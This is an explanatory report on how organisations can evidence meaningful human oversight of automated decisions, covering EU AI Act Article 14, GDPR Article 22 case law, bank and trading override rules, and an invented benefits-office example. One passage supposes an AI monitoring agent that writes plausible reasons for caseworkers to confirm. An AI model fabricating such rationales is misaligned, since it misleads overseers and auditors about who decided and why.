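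*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, begins with a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Phiri claims, without giving figures, that many organisations can show that an override happened but far fewer can show these circumstances. Phiri has since developed a framework for such records, but even without figures, there is a difference between showing that an override happened and showing its circumstances.

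Royce Priem, a commenter, points out that some of these facts, such as what was on the screen and whether the action was still reversible, exist only while the decision is being made. If software doesn't record them at that moment, they can't be recovered through later paperwork.

Reopening the file is a poor substitute and can mislead. By November, the owner of the wage record may have corrected it, and a new version of the tool may compare addresses. An investigator who opened the cleaner's claim would then see a clear warning that the caseworker never saw. If the caseworker had accepted the suspension, the decision would look careless. The office can avoid this by storing the values the screen displayed and the version of the screen layout, which takes far less space than a video.

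The record of which options were available is just as easy to lose. An override button can be visible while its connection to the payment system is down. The software could check that connection every minute and log the result, to show whether the override would have worked at 11:20. The log matters most when a caseworker didn't override, because then there is no reply from the payment system to prove the connection was working.

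Records also need protection against later changes. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends logs in which each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code that the software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. However, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the post is too optimistic in presenting this as a simple method that needs no trusted third party. The office could guard against such recalculation by emailing the day's last fingerprint to its auditor each evening. Fingerprints also can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote.

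According to the post, the largest uncertainty that deployers report is whether assessors want evidence for each action, each session or each day. Until this is settled, it is safer to record each decision separately, since the office can calculate daily totals from individual decisions but not the reverse.

### What logs can never show

A log can record that a file was open for 12 minutes, but not whether the caseworker was thinking about it or was on the telephone for most of that time. A decision made in 20 seconds might be careless, or the caseworker might have recognised a familiar error at once. Very short times across hundreds of files are a reason to look more closely, but if an office sets a minimum time, people will mostly learn to leave files open.

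The log records what the screen displayed, which may differ from what the person noticed. It won't include a manager's remark about the backlog. It also doesn't show which decisions were correct, so the office needs second reviews and planted errors to find out how many were wrong.

Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the forum discussion, suggests recording more of the person's reasoning. Each record would state what the decision was about, what the person was trying to protect, what they were allowed to do, and why they decided as they did. Shiraki argues that people who don't state their aim at the time can later rewrite the reason to suit the outcome. This is a fair point, but people can also write a convincing reason for a decision they barely considered. If each of the four statements took one minute, the longer records would also add five hours of work a day for 75 reviews, a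 third of the invented team's time. The office could reserve the longer form for decisions that are hard to undo.

Software could collect much of the evidence instead. Remy Wehrung expects organisations to use AI monitoring agents that capture the context of each decision and check whether a person could have intervened. Shiraki replies that such an agent can verify that a step took place but can't supply a person's reasons if nobody recorded them. If the agent writes a plausible reason itself and the caseworker only clicks "confirm", the record would look better than one a person had written but be less useful as evidence.

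### The cost to staff

Records that show the override works also show caseworkers' speed, their disagreements with the tool and their mistakes. Staff who expect a manager to use these records against them have a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which is usually the tool's recommendation. Counsellors using the Polish software that sorted jobseekers made very few changes to its results, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

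The AI Act is of limited help. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, if the workers will be "subject to" it. The benefits tool assesses claimants, so it is debatable whether the caseworkers are subject to it. Either way, EU data protection law requires the office to have a definite purpose for the records and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose.

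For the benefits office, that could mean the following rules:

- The log contains the fields in the record above, and no keystrokes, camera images or recordings of the whole screen.
- A code replaces the caseworker's name, and someone outside the team's management holds the key.
- The team leader gets figures for the team, not for individuals.
- The office uses the records to correct decisions, improve the tool and plan training. It opens a disciplinary case only for deliberate misuse, such as changing a relative's claim.
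- Once the period for complaints has passed, it deletes the names and claim details and keeps the totals.

In a team of three, the code gives weak protection because anyone with the rota can guess who C2 is. The rule on what managers may do with the records therefore matters more. The office should agree on that rule with staff before launch, since a promise made after the first dispute won't reassure them.

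Claimants also have an interest in privacy, and every record copies part of someone's earnings into another database. Storing a link to the wage record would avoid the copy, but the link would lead to the corrected version once the wage record's owner fixed it. The office can limit the copy to the few values shown on the screen.

### How banks follow up their overrides

EU banks have kept records of this kind for years. Many use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and sort borrowers into grades that affect how much capital the bank must hold. Staff can override a grade when they have information that the model doesn't take into account.

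Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, as quoted in a bank's question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires banks to document in advance when human judgement may override a model's loan grades and who may approve an override. Banks must also document each override and the people responsible. They must then analyse how the loans with overridden grades turned out, including the results for each person who made overrides.

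The EBA's guidelines distinguish overrides of a model's inputs from overrides of its outputs (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters*, 2017). Banks must also monitor override rates for separate parts of their portfolio and improve the model if overrides are frequent (extract in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*). They regularly compare the model's performance before and after overrides. If overrides have made its predictions significantly worse, the bank has to correct how staff use them.

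Suppose a bank's model expects 4 per cent of 2,000 borrowers to default, and analysts move them all to a grade with an expected default rate of 2 per cent. If 60 borrowers, or 3 per cent, default, the analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, but they overcorrected. The bank couldn't have learned this just by counting overrides.

The benefits office can use several of these practices. It can write down in advance when caseworkers should override the tool, and treat a high override rate as a possible sign of a fault in the tool before blaming the staff. It can also distinguish overrides that correct an input from those that change the output. In the cleaner's case, the wrong wages were an input. Changing "suspend" to "continue" saved that evening's payment, but only correcting the wage record prevents the same error elsewhere.

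Following up the outcomes is much harder. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaulted, whichever grade the borrower was in. The benefits office discovers a wrong suspension mainly when a claimant appeals, and many never do. Suppose 5 in 100 accepted suspensions and 5 in 100 overrides are wrong. One of the five wrongly suspended households appeals, while routine checks later find four of the five overpayments. Overrides would then appear in the records to be wrong four times as often as accepted suspensions. To avoid this, the office has to investigate a random sample of both kinds of decision.

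The analysis of each person's overrides is the part to copy most cautiously. Banks have good reason to know whether one analyst is always too generous. In a benefits office, the same biased figures could make the most careful caseworker look like the worst. If the office analyses individuals at all, it should rely on second reviews instead of these figures.

Old overrides also become less informative when the model changes. The bank that put the question to the EBA argued that applying past overrides to a new model would be incoherent, because staff had made them in response to different risk factors. The EBA did not let banks discard them. A corrected input still counts if the new model uses it. If past output overrides no longer fit, the bank must treat this as a deficiency in its data, adjust for it as far as possible and add a safety margin. The benefits office could likewise keep its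 corrected wage records as test cases for the next version, but start a new count of overrides.

### How trading firms check their controls each year

The EU regulation RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function and, under Article 9, to review their controls every year. The review covers the firm's systems and algorithms, governance and approval arrangements, business continuity plans, and overall compliance with the law on algorithmic trading. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies.

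ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national supervisors published in February, says firms should go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each one and explain why. A missing control is harder to hide in that format than in a general statement such as Knight Capital's certificate, which said only that processes existed.

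The briefing also asks firms for evidence to support their answers. Firms should count how often their pre-trade controls (automatic checks that block faulty orders) are triggered, and use the figures to judge whether the limits are right. They must test these controls before use, after a major change to them, and after an event that suggests they may not be working. They must also record, approve and timestamp every material change to an algorithm. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The benefits office can guard against this by comparing each new version of the tool with the last version it tested, not just with the previous version.

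ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and it says an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. By that standard, an internal auditor or a neighbouring office could validate the benefits office's overrides, but the team leader and the IT department could not. ESMA also expects a firm that uses outside software to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It makes sense for a benefits office to have the same power over its tool.

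The trading rules on overrides don't carry over directly, because the word has almost the opposite meaning in trading. A trader who overrides a block removes a protection against the machine's errors, so ESMA says that traders shouldn't be able to override a "hard" block without a thorough review of its limits. When a caseworker overrides a suspension, the override is itself the protection against the machine's errors, and applying ESMA's strictness to it would defeat its purpose. That strictness should apply to a manager who wants to lift a hold on forty doubtful claims or restart the tool after a stop.

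Trading controls remain uneven despite annual reviews. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA also notes that AI used for algorithmic trading is currently outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Deployers of high-risk systems can therefore use RTS 6 compliance as a model, but it doesn't replace compliance with Article 14.

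The most valuable part of such a report for the benefits office is the list of failures and what happened next. A useful entry on the slow confirmation in the timed drill would give the cause (nobody knew whose job it was), the correction (the payments manager now confirms every hold), the person who approved it and the date of the next drill. If confirmation then takes six minutes instead of 40, the office has evidence that a fault led to a change and that the change worked. The office should save its own records before it lets the supplier install a fix, so that the repair doesn't destroy evidence. Similarly, after a serious incident, the AI Act bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause until it has informed the authorities.

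## How regulators and courts judge claims of human oversight

Authorities can't yet enforce Article 14 of the AI Act, but they have judged claims of human involvement for years under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The restriction doesn't apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, so organisations have a strong reason to claim that someone did.

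### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Decisions covered by the article are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. All three exceptions require safeguards for the person. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

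EU data protection authorities set out the test of human involvement in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. A token review doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record, in its data protection impact assessment, how far people are involved and at what stage. The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people whether or not they object. Rijo reports that the Commission later tried to change that reading.

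In the invented benefits office, caseworkers review 75 of the day's 120 recommended suspensions. If the other 45 take effect at 18:00, they are solely automated decisions, regardless of the office's policy. Consent and contract hardly apply to a public benefit, so the office would need a law that authorises such suspensions and provides safeguards. The 75 are harder to classify because their status depends on what the caseworkers actually did.

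### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

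According to the German court that heard the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated scoring, because the agency could have pointed to the bank, and the bank often couldn't explain the score.

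The Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so even careful reviewers could appear to rely strongly on a tool. If nine in ten of the benefits tool's recommendations are right, good caseworkers will accept most of them. An authority that sees only acceptance rates could reasonably suspect both of the invented teams with the same override rate, and the better team would need its test results to answer that suspicion.

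In a 2025 case, C-203/22, the Court held that the organisation responsible for an automated decision must explain to the affected person the procedure and principles it actually applied. The case arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. If the organisation considers some of this information a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court and can't simply refuse to answer. An Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information, according to Rijo. A benefits office whose supplier won't reveal why the tool flags people may therefore be unable to answer its claimants.

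### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious behaviour, specialist staff in Kraków investigated, and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this description in 2021.

The appeal court disagreed. Two people had signed off on the deactivations, but Uber hadn't shown what either had contributed, what qualifications and knowledge they had, or that anyone had heard the drivers' side first. The court considered the human part little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Both courts examined much the same process, so the case is a warning to organisations that describe their review without documenting it.

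Ola, another ride-hailing company, used fraud scores and earnings profiles in allocating rides, and deducted money from drivers for rides it considered invalid. In a judgment on the same day, the court counted these as automated decisions too. A deployer therefore can't consider only final outcomes such as dismissal. In the benefits office, a ranking that determines whose claim a caseworker opens first could matter in the same way if it regularly delays some people's payments.

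### Foodinho and the missing route to a person

The Italian data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company. Foodinho's software scored couriers and gave those with higher scores earlier access to the best shifts. In 2021 the authority fined the company €2.6 million for violations that included not giving couriers a proper way to reach a person, state their view and contest a decision.

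The second investigation came after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. The company then sent an automatic message to the courier's account saying that it had been deactivated for breaching the terms. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million over how it handled the data of more than 35,000 couriers, again partly because the safeguards for automated decisions were missing.

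Foodinho would have needed someone with the facts to review deactivations before they took effect, and a person couriers could contact afterwards. The benefits office meets the first need by having caseworkers review suspensions before 18:00. A claimant who loses a payment anyway still needs a telephone number that reaches someone who can restore it.

### The Uber fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for missing human review. It imposed the fine under Article 22 and Article 13, which covers what organisations must tell people about their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The fine is the second-largest ever under EU privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over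 drivers’ rights*. The Dutch authority handles such cases against Uber for the whole EU because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

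Accounts of the Uber case differ on how much human review there was. Xinhua describes a lack of "adequate" human review, while Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, describes none. The difference matters to other deployers because they can learn little about how good reviewers have to be from a penalty for having no reviewers. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still change the outcome. Its three earlier Dutch fines are also unresolved, according to Rijo.

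Verdier's word "first" also matters for the benefits office. A driver can't earn during a suspension, even if someone lifts it a week later. A household that loses a payment at 18:00 likewise goes without the money before anyone reviews the file the next morning, so the review comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

### What authorities ask for now

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention for consultation in March 2025. It goes further than the EU guidelines by also covering the reviewer's working conditions. An employee with full formal authority may still add nothing to the decision if they are under time pressure or their screen makes it hard to disagree with the system. The draft groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

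The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves special category data, such as health or ethnicity. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

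The ICO had not finished its detailed guidance on the new rules by mid-November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. Its older guidance on AI is under review but contains a useful test. Decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. For London's councils, LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) recommends review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

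California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. The rules are final, and the relevant duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to White & Case, a law firm cited by Rijo. The rules cover significant decisions by businesses, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, and would not apply to a public benefits office. Their definition of human involvement is the most precise of the four. It requires the person to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision.

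| | EU guidelines | Dutch draft | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewer can change the decision | Reviewer can depart from the output | ICO's older guidance expects power to go against the system | Reviewer can make or change the decision |
| Competence | Required | Training and understanding of the system | ICO's older guidance requires it | Reviewer can interpret and use the output |
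| Time | Not mentioned in the test | Time pressure counts against the organisation | Not in the Act's definition | Not in the definition |
| Information | All relevant data | Relevant facts, including those the system lacks | ICO's older guidance expects reviewers to weigh other factors | The output and other relevant information |
| Proof | Impact assessment records the human role | Testing and monitoring of the intervention | Reviewers who always agree must be able to show real assessment | No measure of quality in the definition |
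| Status | In use since 2018 | Consultation opened in March 2025 | Act applies; new ICO guidance forthcoming in November 2026 | Final; duties start in January 2027 |

All four require a person who can change the result rather than merely pass it on. They also expect that person to consider information beyond the system's output. A caseworker who sees only "Suspend, score 80" would have too little information to meet the standard in either California or the EU.

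The largest difference concerns review time. Only the Dutch draft addresses it directly, although a reviewer with seven seconds per file can't exercise any of the other abilities. Elsewhere, an authority would probably have to treat haste as evidence that nobody properly analysed the information. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't tell the deployer how much time to allow per file.

None of the four authorities sets a minimum catch rate or requires tests with planted errors. An office that tests its caseworkers therefore does more than they expressly ask for in their guidance, but it can't know in advance whether a catch rate of 70 per cent will be enough.

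### Why a reviewer doesn't change the risk class

Under data protection law and California's rules, real human involvement can exempt a decision from the restrictions. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the view that human involvement does not affect whether a system's use is on the AI Act's high-risk list, because the system's purpose stays the same. Under the Act, oversight is a condition for using a high-risk system lawfully. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, summarizes the position as no "human-in-the-loop exemption".

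Human involvement can help a provider show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A provider also can't get the exemption by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

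A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and the draft's examples of profiling include evaluating someone's economic situation or reliability. The benefits tool probably does this when it ranks claimants by how suspicious their earnings look. The supplier could remove the word "suspend" from the screen and show only the ranking, so that the tool no longer recommends anything, but the tool would still be high-risk if the ranking counts as profiling.

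The draft's passage on systems that compare a finished human decision with earlier ones may indicate what the Commission expects from reviewers. It requires "proper" review before anyone changes the decision because of the comparison. The review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must weigh the system's result together with what the first person considered. The system should also explain any discrepancy it flags. The passage concerns one exemption, so it doesn't define oversight under Article 14, but a caseworker's screen that met its requirements would also satisfy the information criterion in the table.

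The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, says the consultation was extended to 23 July and the final version is due by the end of 2026. However, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

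The May draft deals only with classification, so an office can use it to find out whether it needs oversight, but not how much. Deployers have more to gain from the guidance the European Commission promises on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, and from the further guidance promised on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

### The UK committee's report

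The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to strengthen the position of both the reviewer and the person affected. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and organisations would have "an obligation to state when AI systems are being used" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government had two months to respond, and none of the 20 recommendations has any effect unless the government accepts it.

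The committee also criticises technology companies for passing liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. It wants whoever is best placed to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. This is a fair objection to judging oversight only by the deployer's file. If the supplier of the benefits tool left the override out of the standard licence, the supplier is partly responsible for the caseworkers' failure to override. But the supplier can't give caseworkers more hours, so the office would still bear much of the responsibility.

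Crick takes up the committee's concern for the affected person and proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. Contestability is easy to neglect when an organisation concentrates on its overseers. A claimant who doesn't know that a tool was involved can't point out that it matched the wrong wage record. The office could address this by adding two sentences to its suspension letter, one naming the mismatched record and one giving the number of a caseworker who can restore the payment.

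### Evidence that has failed

The disputes these organisations lost were about whether a person contributed anything, or could be reached at all. None of the organisations lost because a test showed that its reviewers missed too many errors. SCHUFA's argument failed because the formal decision-maker relied heavily on the score. Uber described a review team in Kraków but couldn't show what its members knew or contributed. Foodinho lacked an adequate route to human intervention.

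The cases therefore establish a low minimum. They don't settle whether an attentive, qualified reviewer who misses three errors in ten provides enough oversight. Courts and regulators may also need different evidence. A court hearing one driver's claim needs to know who looked at that driver's account, so average results won't be enough. A regulator investigating five years of suspensions needs to know how the process usually worked, which one exemplary case record can't show.

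### Two files from the benefits office

Suppose an authority asks the hypothetical office to show that its suspensions involve meaningful human oversight. The office could send either of two files.

File A contains six screenshots of the dashboard and a two-page policy containing the promise that "a caseworker reviews every recommendation". Under the office's rules in File A, unreviewed suspensions take effect at 18:00. File B contains the results of timed drills, a month of planted-error tests, and records of individual acceptances and overrides. Under the rules in File B, the office holds unreviewed recommendations for five working days and then lets them lapse.

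| Criterion | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A picture of an override button | Caseworkers' overrides, each with the payment system's confirmation |
| Competence | Nothing | 42 of 60 planted errors corrected; 3 of 60 correct recommendations changed |
| Time | A promise to review everything | Opening and decision times for each claim; forty claims held by 16:40 in a drill |
| Information | One screen, with no claim open | What the caseworker saw and which payslips they opened |
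| Proof | The office's own description | Test results, a slow step found in a drill, and a repeat drill after the correction |

File A fails even without an inspection of the software, because the office has 15 staff hours a day for reviews that need 24. In a month of 20 working days, 900 suspensions would take effect without anyone opening the claim, and about 90 of them would be wrong. The policy makes the office's position worse, because it shows that managers either didn't check their promise or knew it was untrue.

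An individual complaint would reveal the weakness of File A just as quickly. If a claimant asks who decided to stop a payment on 3 March, the answer isn't in the screenshots. File B records the caseworker's code, the evidence on the screen and the reason for the decision. For the claims that caseworkers reviewed, File B would probably satisfy the human involvement test in the EU guidelines. The remaining recommendations affect no one unless a caseworker approves them.

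File B doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Caseworkers still miss about three errors in ten, so some households lose money after a genuine review. The authority could accept that a human made those decisions and still find that the oversight was too weak for the risk, or that the suspensions broke benefits law. It might also ask whether someone outside the office chose the planted errors.

The authority should also ask whether caseworkers catch a smaller share of errors for some groups than for others. Suppose 20 of the 60 planted errors involved people with irregular earnings, and caseworkers caught nine of those (45 per cent) but 33 of the other 40 (83 per cent). The samples are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and it affects the people for whom the tool is already least reliable. The office could stop the tool from recommending suspensions for irregular earners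 until a new test shows an improvement, and record that decision in the file before the authority asks for it.
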